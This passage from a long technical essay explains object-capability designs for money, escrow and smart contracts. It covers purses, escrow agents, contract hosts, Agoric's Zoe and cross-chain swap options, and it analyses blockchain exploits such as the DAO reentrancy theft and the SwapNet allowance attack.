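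But the two versions treat wrappers differently. The table recognizes only the original purse, so it rejects a wrapper that forwards messages to it. The E version accepts the wrapper, because the box it passes on is genuine. This is convenient, but it breaks revocation. If Alice lends Bob a purse through a simple caretaker, he can ask for the box and keep it. After she disables the caretaker, he can put the box in a fake purse and still withdraw her money. She would have to block `getDecr` or use a more elaborate wrapper.

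Sealers also depend on turns. In *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, Stefan and Mitchell tested several capability patterns, including a common way to build a sealer, using a program that explores every reachable state of a small model. In this sealer, the unsealer clears a shared slot, tells the box to put its contents there, and then reads the slot. The pattern worked in sequential code. But when the steps were separate messages between concurrent objects, an attacker could present a fake box and wait for somebody else to open a real one at the right moment. The unsealer would then return the real box's contents to the attacker. In a mint built this way, those contents would be another customer's decrement function.

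Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the attack in a subset of E that uses only eventual sends, and the unsealer revealed the secret "in negligible time". Full E isn't vulnerable, because the three steps can run in one turn. Their repair makes each box write its own identity into the slot along with its contents, so the unsealer can check which box it opened. The model checker found no attack on the repaired version, although the model was small and did not include object creation.

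### Stating what the code enforces

The 2000 paper also gave an informal list of what the mint should guarantee, which Drossopoulou and Noble (2013), in *The Need for Capability Policies*, reprint. In slightly different words:

1. Anyone with two purses of the same currency can move money between them.
2. Only a holder of the mint can change the total amount of its currency.
3. The mint can inflate its own currency and no other.
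4. Nobody can affect the balance of a purse they don't have.
5. Balances are always whole numbers, zero or more.
6. A report of a successful deposit is as trustworthy as the purse that received it.

The sixth is why Bob deposits into a purse he already trusts and ignores anything the payment purse reports about itself.

Drossopoulou and Noble complain that none of these rules appears in the code. For instance, the programmer enforces the second rule through a combination of checks, private variables and the way new purses are set up. In a Java-like version of the mint, each purse has a private field that refers to its mint. Adding a harmless-looking method, `getMint`, that returns this field would let every customer create money.

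Ordinary specifications usually describe what a method does when somebody calls it under the right conditions, which is enough for the first rule but not for the second and fourth. Those two set conditions that must be true before an effect can happen, and they have to hold whatever other code people later add to the system. *Policy as Types* (2013) calls this property "deniability" and makes access to an account a necessary condition for changing its balance.

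Writing the rules down exactly was difficult. Drossopoulou and Noble found the second rule ambiguous, because it could mean that somebody who changes the money supply must have access to the mint, or that the mint must have run one of its methods. They also found an unstated assumption that purses are never destroyed. If Alice loses her last reference to a purse and the system reclaims its memory, the money supply shrinks, as it does when somebody burns a banknote. They formally specified five of the six rules in *How to Break the Bank* (2014) and argued that existing specification languages lacked the concepts needed. *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs* (2020) continued this work with a language for specifying the behavior of a whole module instead of one method at a time.

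These papers were mainly about stating the rules. A more recent one, by Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about External Calls*, gives a logic for proving that code obeys them even when it calls programs written by strangers. Its example is a shop with an account. Anyone with a reference to the account can pay money in, but withdrawing also takes a key, which is a separate object. In simplified notation, the central rule is

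∀ account a, number b: { protected(a.key) ∧ a.balance ≥ b }.

Here "protected" means roughly that no outside object within reach of the current call holds the key. If both conditions are true when outside code starts running, they must still be true whenever outside code is running, until that call returns. So the balance can't fall below b during the call unless an outsider could already get the key.

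Drossopoulou and colleagues compare three versions of the account that share the same withdrawal method, which correctly asks for the key. One version also lets anybody replace the key, so a thief can install a new one and withdraw $1,000. The other two versions obey the rule. One fixes the key permanently, and the other requires the old key to change it. The researchers checked the proofs for their running example with the proof assistant Coq.

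This is strong evidence that programmers can verify the security of such code, but the proofs cover a small sequential language and a keyed account, not the purses above. They also show only that the code obeys the rule somebody chose to write. In the example, the shop hands over the goods only if its balance has risen by exactly the price. A customer who overpays by a dollar gets neither the goods nor a refund, and the rule about the shop's balance still holds.

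### What the issuer can still do

Alice and Bob have to trust the bank with their money, but with nothing else. The bank can call `mint(1000000)` at any time. Alice's purse would still show $90, but the total supply in the example would rise from $125 to $1,000,125. The second rule permits this because the bank holds the mint. The third rule limits the damage to the bank's own currency, so people who hold purses from other issuers lose nothing.

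The nineteen lines give the bank no way to freeze or empty a particular customer's purse, but the bank controls the machine and can run different code. Its customers hold only remote references, so they can't verify which code is running. The bank can also watch every deposit. The ERights page says money transfers should be "blinded", which would hide from the issuer which payment it is processing, but its implementation doesn't do this.

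The bank can also disappear. Miller and colleagues note that a machine that has crashed permanently looks the same from outside as a very slow one. Bob's promise would stay unresolved, and he would have to decide when to stop waiting. Every purse at the bank would be useless. The code has no operation for turning a balance back into the cash that Alice paid in, so her claim to that cash depends on an agreement outside the program.

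Even with an honest bank, Alice takes a risk because she pays first. If Bob takes the $10 and never sends the goods, the mint has no way to return her money.

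## How can strangers trade through a program?

A mint moves money in only one direction, so in every sale somebody has to go first. A vending machine avoids this problem without relying on a court. It holds both the drinks and the customer's coins, releases a drink only after the coins are in, and returns the coins if it can't deliver. A customer can still walk away halfway through, but has to leave the coins behind. The vending machine was Nick Szabo's standard example of a "smart contract", a term he coined in the 1990s for a program that enforces the terms of a deal, or at least makes them expensive to break. Miller and Stiegler point out in *The digital path* that a machine that handed out the drink before asking for money would need somebody to make customers pay. Holding both sides' assets until the deal succeeds or fails, which bankers call escrow, removes that need.

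Escrow ties up money and goods while the parties wait. Miller and Stiegler did not expect it to dominate online trade, because reputation and credit tie up less. They focused on escrow because it is easier to build and works for people who have no reputation.

A vending machine acts on behalf of the drinks company, and its customers know that. Two strangers on equal terms need a third party that both trust. Miller and Stiegler compare negotiating a contract to designing the rules of a board game that both sides would be willing to play. The third party is a program called the board manager, which keeps track of the board and allows only legal moves, as a chess program does for two human players.

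In their simplest game, Alice trades money for Bob's stock. Alice may put money on her square and Bob may put stock on his, in either order, and each may take the piece back. When both pieces are on the board, Bob may also pick up Alice's money. After that, the only legal move is for Alice to pick up the stock. Placing a piece on the board actually transfers it to the party that runs the game, so when Alice places her money, the issuer moves it out of her purse.

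### Ten dollars for seven shares

The 2013 JavaScript paper by Miller and colleagues gives code for a similar trade. Alice wants to pay $10 for 7 of Bob's shares, and neither will go first. A money issuer and a stock issuer run the mint code, one counting dollars and the other shares. A fifth party, the escrow agent, runs the exchange without knowing anything about either issuer.

Alice puts $10 in a payment purse, makes an empty purse for the shares, and creates a promise that she can use to cancel. She sends the agent a record, `a`, containing these and the number of shares she needs. Bob sends a matching record, `b`, in which he states the price. If he asks for $12, the trade fails because Alice's payment purse holds only $10.

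The names below differ slightly from the original. An exclamation mark in place of a dot means an eventual send.

```
 1  const transfer = (decisionP, fromP, toP, amount) => {
 2    const makeEscrowP = Q.join(fromP ! makePurse, toP ! makePurse);
 3    const escrowP = makeEscrowP ! ();
 4    Q(decisionP).then(
 5      () => { toP ! deposit(amount, escrowP); },      // deliver
 6      () => { fromP ! deposit(amount, escrowP); });   // refund
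 7    return escrowP ! deposit(amount, fromP);          // put in escrow
 8  };
 9  const failOnly = (cancelP) =>
10    Q(cancelP).then((reason) => { throw reason; });
11  const escrowExchange = (a, b) => {
12    let decide;
13    const decisionP = Q.promise((resolve) => { decide = resolve; });
14    decide(Q.race([
15      Q.all([
16        transfer(decisionP, a.moneyFrom, b.moneyTo, b.moneyNeeded),
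17        transfer(decisionP, b.stockFrom, a.stockTo, a.stockNeeded)
18      ]),
19      failOnly(a.cancelP),
20      failOnly(b.cancelP)
21    ]));
22    return decisionP;
23  };
```

Lines 16 and 17 start two transfers, one for the money and one for the stock. In the first phase, each transfer gets a new, empty escrow purse from the relevant issuer (line 3) and tries to deposit the owner's assets in it (line 7). `Q.all` waits for both deposits. If both succeed, the second phase begins, and line 5 of each transfer delivers the assets to the other side. If either deposit fails, `Q.all` fails immediately and line 6 returns whatever is in escrow.

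| | Alice's payment purse | Money in escrow | Bob's money purse | Bob's stock purse | Stock in escrow | Alice's stock purse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 | – | $0 | 7 | – | 0 |
| After the first phase | $0 | $10 | $0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Trade completed | $0 | $0 | $10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Trade failed | $10 | $0 | $0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Bob's purse holds only five shares. The stock issuer rejects the deposit of seven, and Alice gets her $10 back. Line 6 also tries to return seven shares to Bob from an empty escrow purse, but the stock issuer rejects that too, so it does no harm.

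Bob might also stall by sending the agent a promise for his stock purse and leaving it unresolved while Alice's $10 is in escrow. Alice can then cancel. `Q.race` takes the outcome of whichever promise resolves first, so the trade fails if her cancellation arrives before both deposits succeed, and otherwise it goes through. The agent makes this decision once, on one machine, so the two transfers can't have different outcomes. Miller and colleagues say the trade then succeeds or fails "promptly", meaning once the machines are running and can reach each other.

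In the mailing-list discussion that followed the paper's announcement (Miller 2013, *New paper*), a participant said that real examples were hard to find because hardly anyone was writing capability code for parties who distrusted each other in such detail.

### Two thefts

Alice cancels by fulfilling her promise with a reason for leaving, and `failOnly` turns that fulfillment into a failure. Without it, the race would treat her fulfilled promise as a success. She could exploit this by sending the agent an unresolved promise for her payment purse, waiting until Bob's shares were probably in escrow, and then canceling. The decision would be to go ahead, so line 5 would deliver the seven shares to Alice. Bob would get nothing, because no money had reached escrow. With `failOnly`, the race can succeed only if both deposits are completed.

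The other theft involves the escrow purse. The agent has never dealt with the money issuer, so it has to get a purse through Alice or Bob. If it used Alice's purse to make a new one, she could supply a fake that reports a successful deposit without moving any money, and she would get the shares for free. If it used Bob's purse, line 7 would pass Alice's payment purse to an object that Bob had written, which could take the $10 and report a failure.

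Line 2 therefore gets the `makePurse` function from both purses and uses `Q.join` to check that they are the same object. If they aren't, the trade fails. A genuine purse always supplies the genuine function, so a dishonest trader's purse has to supply it as well, and line 3 then creates a genuine escrow purse. For this to work, the mint must create `makePurse` once for each currency and give every purse the same function. The nineteen-line mint above defines `makePurse: () => mint(0)` inside each purse, which creates a new function every time, so its purses would fail the comparison.

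*Trains, Hotels, and Async* (Tribble 2019) gives a later version of the escrow, which compares the issuers that the two purses name. With either test, the agent learns only that Alice and Bob accept the same issuer, not whether the issuer is honest or its money is worth anything.

### What the agent can guarantee

In *Swapsies on the Internet* (2015), Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller tried to state exactly what such an agent guarantees. They wanted to allow trades between purses of different designs, perhaps through a clearing house, so they couldn't rely on a shared function. Querying a purse to find out whether it is trustworthy doesn't help, because a fake purse can return "yes".

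They use deposits of zero instead. A genuine purse accepts a deposit only from another genuine purse that it can trade with. So if `d.deposit(0, s)` reports success, then

d is genuine → s is genuine.

A successful deposit in the other direction gives the reverse implication. After both deposits, the agent knows that the purses are either both genuine or both fake, but not which.

Even a deposit of zero is risky, because a fake purse that receives a reference to a full one can empty it. The agent therefore makes an empty escrow purse from the seller's money purse and tries to deposit zero from it into the buyer's purse. If the escrow purse is fake and the buyer's is genuine, the deposit fails, and the agent stops before passing the buyer's money to anything the seller supplied. If the deposit succeeds, the agent tries one in the other direction, then runs the same tests for the goods.

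Four outcomes are possible:

| | All four purses are genuine | At least one purse is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | The swap took place | Both money purses are fake, or both goods purses are, or all four |
| Agent reports failure | No balance changed | No genuine balance changed, unless a fake purse already had access to it |

When an escrow reports success, that does not guarantee that the participants were trustworthy or that they faced no risk. Drossopoulou and two colleagues concluded that nobody can write an escrow whose report would guarantee either. If two fake money purses vouch for each other, no test within the exchange can expose them. The result surprised all three researchers, including Miller, who had helped develop the original escrow.

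The guarantee is still useful to a trader whose own money and goods purses are genuine. A reported success means the swap happened, while a reported failure means it didn't and the trader's purses are in no more danger than before. This is most of what an honest trader needs from an escrow agent, although the purses may already have been in considerable danger. A fake purse could pass the escrow purse to a third object that doesn't check it properly and get that object to pay out a victim's money, so Drossopoulou and colleagues had to settle for a weaker rule about bystanders than they wanted.

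They proved by hand, in 16 pages, that their code satisfies the specification. A companion report, *Reasoning about Risk and Trust in an Open World* (2015), sets out a logic for such proofs. Their model leaves out concurrency, exceptions, network errors and mutually suspicious machines. The proof therefore supports the logic of escrow more than it supports the 2013 code, whose race and cancellations depend on concurrency.

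### Who runs the contract?

Alice and Bob may find a company that specializes in plain exchanges, but probably not one for the unusual contract they have just invented. Miller and colleagues therefore separate the contract from the party that runs it. A contract host runs any code the players agree on and confines it so that it can't reach the host's other contracts.

Bob starts by sending the host the source code. The host returns one token for each side of the contract. A token is an empty object that nobody can forge, and the host keeps a private table of what each one is for. Bob sends Alice a token, the source code and the number of the side she is to play. In code, the two requests are:

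```
const tokensP = host ! setup(source);               // Bob
const outcomeP = host ! play(token, source, 0, a);  // Alice
```

Alice has no reason to believe Bob. She can confirm that the token belongs to a host she trusts, but that host may be running thousands of contracts, including one that gives all her money to Bob. So she reads the source code he sent and, if she likes it, sends it to the host with the token. The host compares her copy with the code it is running, and her side number with the one assigned to the token. If either differs, it throws an error and never passes her record to the contract. If both match, it deletes the token from the table, stores her record, and starts the contract once every player has joined.

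Bob saw Alice's token before she did, so he could use it himself. If he did, her request would fail, but she would lose nothing. Once she has used it, nobody else can take her side of the trade.

The comparison shows that Alice and Bob are following the same text, but not that Alice understands it. Miller and Stiegler expected most people to choose a standard contract and fill in the blanks.

They call the host's service "oblivious escrow", because the host holds assets and releases them under the agreed conditions without understanding either. The escrow purses are objects at the two issuers, but the host holds the references to them, and nothing in the code stops a dishonest host from ignoring the contract and keeping both the $10 and the shares. Miller and Stiegler rely on the host's reputation and mention cryptographic protocols that would limit the loss. An issuer can also cheat, but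 the 2013 paper analyzes only misbehavior by Alice or Bob.

### How a contract creates something new to trade

An exchange moves existing rights, but a covered call option creates a new one. In the board-game version, Bob puts his stock on the board at the start, and neither player may pick it up. If Alice puts the agreed price on the board before a set deadline, she gets the stock and Bob gets the money. If she doesn't, Bob gets his stock back. The option is "covered" because the stock is already in escrow, so Alice doesn't have to rely on Bob to produce it later.

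Alice's seat at the board has value until the deadline. If the exercise price is $10 and the stock rises to $15, she can make $5 by exercising the option. To let her sell the seat, the contract host also acts as its issuer. It cancels her access and gives the buyer, Fred, new access, much as a bank moves money between purses. Fred can pay for the seat through a second contract on a different host, where the seat is one of the pieces.

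Fred has to find out what he is buying. The first host has no information about what the contract means, but with Alice's permission it can give him the source code, the current state of the board, and the amount and issuer of everything in escrow. This is enough in theory, but in practice Fred may need Alice to explain the contract. He can check her explanation against the code or pay someone else to do so. If the contract depends on customs that only Alice and Bob know, Fred may give up, and Alice would lose the sale.

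Agoric's *Covered Call Contract*, documentation from a company that builds smart-contract software, gives a worked example with toy currencies. Here Alice writes the option by putting 3 moola in escrow and offering them for 7 simoleans. The contract gives her a transferable invitation, which is itself the option. The invitation lists the expiration date, the clock that determines it, the assets in escrow and the price. Alice gives it to Bob, who sells it to Dave for 1 buck through an ordinary swap. Dave then exercises it by paying the 7 simoleans, so he gets the 3 moola for a total of 7 simoleans and 1 buck.

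Readable terms spare Dave much of Fred's work, but he still has to check the right things. In the printed sample code, he checks the wrong ones before buying. He checks that the item for sale comes from the moola issuer and that its price is in simoleans, but Bob is selling an invitation for bucks, so Dave would turn down an honest offer.

### What you asked for, or your money back

The contract code in the 2013 exchange controls the escrow purses, so a bug in it can lose everyone's assets even if the host is honest. Agoric's Zoe, a JavaScript framework for running contracts, keeps the assets out of the contract's control. *Zoe vs. the Low-Level Status Quo* (Tribble 2019) introduced Zoe to people who worry, before sending money to a contract, that they have missed something in its code.

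A user gives Zoe a proposal with three parts: what the user gives, what the user wants in return, and when the user may leave. In the swap described in Agoric's *Zoe*, one player offers three bricks for five wool. Zoe takes the bricks into escrow and tells the contract only about the proposal. A second player checks that the invitation comes from the genuine swap contract and offers five wool for three bricks. The contract finds that the offers match and asks Zoe to reallocate the assets. Zoe does so only if the total supply stays the same and every player's payout satisfies

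payout ≥ want or payout ≥ give.

Agoric calls this rule offer safety. In an example from Agoric's *Offer Safety*, someone who offers $100 for an event ticket ends up with at least the ticket or at least the $100. The contract may give more, such as a refund plus a general admission ticket. But the rule protects only what the user writes down, so if someone leaves the "want" part empty, the contract may keep the whole payment. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a contract works as it should. A crooked auction could award the ticket to a friend who bid less, as long as the seller received the minimum price and the losing bidders got refunds.

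A refund also has to arrive at some point. Agoric's *How Zoe Ensures You Won't Leave Empty Handed* describes three arrangements, in which the user can leave at any time, leaves automatically after a deadline, or gives up the right to leave. A covered call needs the deadline, since otherwise the writer could withdraw the assets as soon as their price rose. Zoe itself handles requests to leave, so the contract's code can't block them. Agoric also designed Zoe to pay everyone out if a contract crashes, but had not yet built this into its test network when it wrote the description.

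None of this helps if the issuer is dishonest. *Limited Risk from Bad Issuers*, a page from the developers' wiki, lists what Fred relies on when he uses a swap on one copy of Zoe to buy an option that exists on another. Five issuers, both copies of Zoe, and any blockchain that either copy runs on must behave well, and both contracts must mean what he thinks they mean. If he is wrong only about the contracts, he may waste the price of the option, but he won't lose the payment he offers to exercise it unless he gets the asset. According to the page, Zoe did not yet give all the intended guarantees for an offer that mixes good and bad issuers.

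### The free option

Bob can profit from stalling even if he steals nothing. Alice's $10 is in escrow, and he still hasn't released his stock purse. He can cancel and sell the seven shares elsewhere if they rise to $12, or complete the trade and collect $10 if they fall to $8. Alice has given him the right to sell at a fixed price, which traders call a put option, and he has paid nothing for it. Tribble makes the same objection to transactions that lock accounts at two banks: "Last participant is an uncompensated option."

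In the 2013 exchange, the option lasts only until Alice loses patience and cancels. The problem is worse when the assets are on two blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain together) and the traders have no common host. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (Engel, Herlihy and Xue, 2021) explains the usual method. Alice has guilders on one chain and wants Bob's florins on the other. She picks a secret number s and publishes h = H(s), where H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. She puts her guilders in a contract that pays Bob if he presents s within 2Δ and otherwise refunds her, where Δ is the time news of one chain takes to reach the other trader. Bob puts his florins in a contract that pays Alice if she presents s within Δ. Alice reveals s when she takes the florins, and Bob then uses it to take the guilders.

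Bob's contract has to expire first. If both lasted 2Δ, Alice could reveal s at the last moment and leave Bob no time to use it. Alice can't withdraw her guilders until the deadline, so Bob can watch the market before he commits his florins. Once he has committed them, Alice can also watch the market before she reveals s.

The remedy is to charge for the option. Each trader posts a premium, often around 2% of the amount at stake, which goes to the other if the trader backs out. Let p_a be what Alice should pay Bob for abandoning the swap, and p_b what Bob should pay her. If Alice never reveals s, Bob can't collect the guilders, so the contracts treat him as having backed out too and pay his premium to her. Alice therefore has to post p_a + p_b, which leaves Bob with

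(p_a + p_b) − p_b = p_a.

Posting a premium creates a smaller version of the same problem, because whoever posts one first can be left waiting. Engel and colleagues suggest building up the amounts in steps. For example, Bob risks 1 coin to protect 100 of Alice's, which then protect 1,000 of Bob's. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (2021) argues that the risk can be made as small as the traders like but probably never zero, since somebody always has to put something in escrow first. *Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) describes other proposals that split a swap into many tiny ones or have Alice buy the option outright, and it adds a way to resell the option. *4-Swap* (2025) combined the premiums with the main deposits, so the whole exchange takes four transactions.

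Tribble would use options on purpose. Suppose a traveler wants both a train ticket and a hotel room, or neither, and the two sellers use different systems. The traveler requests a covered call on each, waits until both are granted, and then exercises both or lets them lapse. This avoids locking both systems until everyone agrees. The traveler could also collect options on several hotels and choose the best combination. Tribble doesn't mention a price for these options in the slides, but a hotel would presumably want to charge for holding a room that someone may not take. The traveler also has to exercise each option separately, so if the connection to the hotel fails and isn't restored before that option's deadline, the traveler may end up with a train ticket but no room.

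## Why do blockchain contracts fail in ways capability designers warned about?

Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015, lets strangers make contracts on a host that no single company runs. Thousands of computers execute each contract and agree on the result, so a dishonest operator can't simply keep the assets. But Ethereum's designers did not adopt E's rules for how one program should call another. On Ethereum, calling a contract runs its code immediately, before the caller has finished its own work, and contracts usually decide what to allow by checking who is calling. Miller and his colleagues had described the danger of immediate calls in 2005, and Hardy had used the example of a compiler to show the danger of checking identities in 1988.

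### A balance with two listeners

The earlier example of listeners who hear about a changed balance in the wrong order comes from *Concurrency Among Strangers*. There, one listener is a finance program that acts when the balance falls too low, and another is a spreadsheet that displays the balance. In JavaScript, the method that publishes a new balance would look like this:

```
1  setStatus: (newStatus) => {
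2    status = newStatus;
3    for (const listener of listeners) {
4      listener.statusChanged(newStatus);   // runs the listener's code now
5    }
6  }
```

Suppose the balance falls to $50. The finance program receives the update first and deposits $100, which calls `setStatus` again with $150. When the original loop resumes, it leaves the spreadsheet displaying $50 until the next change.

The same six lines allow other kinds of plan interference. If the finance program crashes while handling the notice, the loop stops and the spreadsheet never receives it. If the finance program registers a new listener during the loop, minor details of the code determine whether that listener receives notice of the current change.

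The 2005 paper tries several ways to fix this with a lock that admits one program at a time. If the object stays locked while it notifies its listeners, two programs can end up waiting for each other forever. If it unlocks first, or starts a separate thread for each notice, a later notice can overtake an earlier one. The paper concedes that programmers can usually avoid these hazards when programs run one step at a time and everyone means well. Ethereum does execute transactions one at a time, but anyone may publish a contract, so its programmers can't assume good intentions.

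### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose members would vote on which projects to finance. In the spring of 2016 it sold about 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws* puts the value at the time at about $150 million. A member could leave and take out a share of the money, but the code paid the member before it updated the member's balance. Here is the fault in miniature:

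```
1  const withdraw = (caller) => {
2    const amount = balances.get(caller);
3    caller.receive(amount);      // runs the caller's own code
4    balances.set(caller, 0);
5  };
```

Suppose the fund holds 100 coins and Mallory contributed 10 of them. Mallory's `receive` method accepts the coins and calls `withdraw` again. The first call hasn't reached line 4 yet, so the second call also finds a balance of 10. Programmers call it reentrancy when a contract runs again before its earlier call has finished updating its state.

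| | Mallory's recorded balance | Mallory has received | Fund holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| After the first payment | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| After the second payment | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| After the fifth payment | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| After all the calls return | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The other members still have claims to 90 coins, but the fund has only 50. According to Drossopoulou and colleagues, a correct version would ensure that the fund always holds at least the sum of its members' balances. The code above breaks this rule at the first payment, when members' claims total 100 coins and the fund holds 90. This would be harmless if nobody could act before line 4. The nineteen-line mint is safe because it runs only its own code between checking a balance and changing it.

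On June 17, 2016, an attacker used the flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million according to DAO Wiki's *How-To withdraw funds from the withdrawal contract*. The price of ether fell by a third within hours, according to a lecture by Osterrieder (2025). The stolen ether went into an offshoot of the fund whose rules kept the attacker from spending it for several weeks. Meanwhile, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to drain about 8.1 million ether and keep it from other thieves, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*. Ethereum's developers planned to freeze the attacker's share but abandoned the plan when someone found that the new code would expose the network to another attack.

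They then changed the ledger itself. On July 20, a new version of Ethereum's software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' contracts into a recovery contract that repaid the members. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who kept the ledger, adopted it immediately. Fortune (2016) called the change the "nuclear option," and some dissenters kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. The members got their money back only because most operators agreed to override a contract that the network had executed exactly as written. A dishonest contract host has the same power to override a contract, but on Ethereum using it takes a majority.

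### Update first, or lock the door

*A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) lists three standard defenses. A contract can update its own records before it calls anyone else, a pattern called checks-effects-interactions. If lines 3 and 4 above were swapped, Mallory's balance would already be zero when the second call arrived. A contract can also lock itself until its first call finishes, or send money with so little gas, the fee for computation, that the recipient's code can do almost nothing. Ethereum's locks avoid the deadlocks that worried Miller and his colleagues because a locked contract rejects a second call instead of making it wait.

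These defenses are cheap, and they are the mainstream answer to reentrancy. Their weakness is that programmers apply them to one contract at a time. Yao, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *A Language for Smart Contracts with Secure Control Flow (Technical Report)*, describe a 2020 attack on Uniswap, an exchange that sets prices by keeping the product of its two token balances constant. Suppose it holds 100 X and 100 Y, a product of 10,000. A customer who sells 25 X should receive 20 Y, since

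(100 + 25) × (100 − 20) = 10,000.

When Uniswap collects the 25 X, the X token's contract notifies the seller, and the seller's code immediately sells another 25 X. Neither token has moved yet, so Uniswap again offers 20 Y, although a fair second sale would bring only about 13.3. When both sales finish, Uniswap holds 150 X and 60 Y, a product of 9,000. Uniswap and the token contract each followed checks-effects-interactions and looked safe on its own.

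A larger theft of the same family came in 2025. GMX lets traders bet on cryptocurrency prices against a shared pool, and investors buy shares in the pool. Part of each share's value comes from the losses of traders who bet on falling prices, known as shorts. GMX calculated these losses as

size of the bets × (market price − average entry price) ÷ average entry price.

BlockSec's *#4 GMX Incident* (2026), an analysis by a blockchain security company, explains how an attacker corrupted the average on July 9, 2025. GMX's order book paid ether to an address the attacker had chosen, and the payment triggered the attacker's code. The order book had a lock, so the code couldn't call it again. But the vault that held the pool was a separate contract, and GMX opened it while an order was in progress. The attacker's code called the vault directly to open short positions, skipping the contract that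 updated the average.

After five rounds, the recorded average had fallen by a factor of about 57. If the market price was still near the original average, each new dollar of shorts then added about $56 to the pool's stated assets. The attacker bought shares, inflated their price with more shorts, and cashed them in for a profit of about $42 million, less than 14 minutes after setting up the attack contract. The lock had been in place for four years. CertiK's *GMX Incident Analysis* calls the attacker a white hat (a well-intentioned hacker) who returned the money and received a 10% bounty. Cohney and Hoffman's *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (2020) notes that the losers from coding errors have often paid the winners to reverse the transactions.

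### Asking who is calling

Most Ethereum tokens follow a standard called ERC-20, under which a token is a contract with a table of balances. If Alice wants an exchange to be able to spend up to $100 of her balance, she tells the token contract to give the exchange an allowance, because she can't send it a purse with $100 in it. When the exchange later requests the money, the token contract checks the caller's address against the allowance, which makes the record of allowances an access control list. Because setting an allowance costs a fee each time, many applications request an unlimited one so they never have to ask again.

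SwapNet searched several exchanges for the best price, and its contract let users specify which exchange to call and what message to send. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) reconstructs an attack on January 25, 2026, in which the attacker gave SwapNet's contract the address of a token contract instead of an exchange, with the message `transferFrom(victim, attacker, amount)`. SwapNet sent the message. The token contract transferred the victim's tokens to the attacker because the call came from SwapNet and the victim had given SwapNet an allowance. Tymshare's compiler had the same flaw when it used its own authority to write to its billing file after a user supplied the file's name.

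The victims had reached SwapNet through a trading app, Matcha Meta. Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* puts the loss at $13.43 million from 18 users, one of whom lost about $13.34 million. The theft began 12 blocks after that user's balance became exposed, so the attacker had probably been waiting for a large target. By default, the app sent approvals through another contract. Revoke.cash's *SwapNet Hack* explains that this contract lets an exchange service use each approval for only one trade. About 90% of transactions used the default setting, and the attack put none of those users at risk. The victims had turned the setting off, which Matcha Meta no longer allows.

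The security researcher Weilin Li, quoted by DL News, called the SwapNet theft the largest attack of its kind he had seen, apart from phishing. Yao and colleagues report that a thief tricked another exchange service, Dexible, in the same way in 2023. On the same day as the SwapNet theft, Aperture Finance lost about $3.67 million to a similar flaw. Aperture's contract did check afterwards that it had received the right amount, but it let the attacker set that amount, and the attacker set it to zero.

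With purses, Alice would send SwapNet only the money for one trade. An attacker could name Alice but would have no reference to any of her purses, and SwapNet wouldn't keep one after the trade. But capabilities don't guarantee that people will work this way. If Alice left a purse holding $13 million with SwapNet for convenience, and SwapNet looked up its customers' purses by name, an attacker could use the same bug to empty it.

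Addresses can also cause failures when nobody can steal anything. Cohney and Hoffman describe Lockdrop, a professionally audited contract that held nearly $300 million of investors' money in 2019. For each deposit, it created a small new contract to hold the money, then checked that the new contract's balance exactly equaled the deposit. Anyone could send a tiny amount to the next contract's address in advance. The balance would then never match the deposit, and the whole process would freeze permanently. Somebody noticed the flaw in time. In an object-capability system, only the creator holds a reference to a new object, so a stranger could not have sent money to the new contract.

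### What eventual sends cost

E addresses reentrancy by replacing the immediate call with an eventual send. If line 3 of the withdrawal code read `caller ! receive(amount)`, the payment would wait in a queue until the turn ended. By the time Mallory's code ran, the recorded balance would be zero. Programmers would no longer have to remember to put lines 3 and 4 in the right order, because either order would be safe.

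Other programs can still act between turns. Suppose a version of Uniswap quotes 20 Y for a customer's 25 X in one turn, requests the X, and pays when it arrives in a later turn. If a second customer asks for a quote while the first payment is on its way, Uniswap will offer 20 Y again. It will end up with 150 X and 60 Y, as in the attack, even though no call was reentrant. To prevent this, the programmer has to collect the X first, then calculate the price and record the sale in a single turn. The listener example has the same problem. A spreadsheet on the same machine can read the balance and register for updates in one turn, but from another machine these are two messages, and the balance may change between them. The 2005 paper's solution is to have the publisher send the current balance to every new listener.

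Queuing messages between contracts doesn't remove the risks of basing authority on identity, as failures on NEAR, a blockchain whose contracts call each other asynchronously, show. When someone sends tokens to a contract on NEAR, a later step refunds whatever the contract didn't use. Only the token contract should be able to trigger that step, but the programmers of a token called SWEAT left out the one line that checks this. In April 2026, the security company Fireblocks reports, an attacker called the refund function directly and had victims' balances "refunded" to the attacker's account. One victim lost more than 8.5 million tokens, worth at least $170,000. Fireblocks then used AI agents to search other contracts and found the same omission in HOT, a token with over 22 million holders, whose maintainers fixed it that day. In E, every eventual send that expects an answer carries a resolver,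 an object that confers the right to answer that one message, so an outsider without the resolver can't supply a false answer.

Eventual sends also give up the ability to undo a whole transaction, which Ethereum's users value. An Ethereum transaction can pass through many contracts, and if any step fails, the network can undo all of them. A trader can therefore buy a token on one exchange and sell it on another without risking a half-completed deal. Flash loans also depend on this. The lender needs no collateral because the network undoes the loan unless the borrower repays it within the same transaction. Decentralized finance, the collection of exchanges and lenders that run as contracts, relies heavily on such combinations. Thieves use them too, and GMX's attacker took out a flash loan of about $7.5 million for the final step of the attack. With eventual sends, nobody can undo a contract's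 turn in this way once it has ended and its messages have gone out.

Canceling a whole transaction when one payment fails isn't always right either. In the game King of the Ether Throne, each new king paid the previous one. Yao and colleagues explain that the contract ignored failed payments, so it crowned the new king and kept the money owed to the old one. But if a failed payment had canceled the whole transaction, a king whose program refused all payments could have stayed king forever. As with the crashing listener, one party's failure would have stopped somebody else's plan. With an eventual send, the contract could crown the new king immediately and deal with the failed payment separately.

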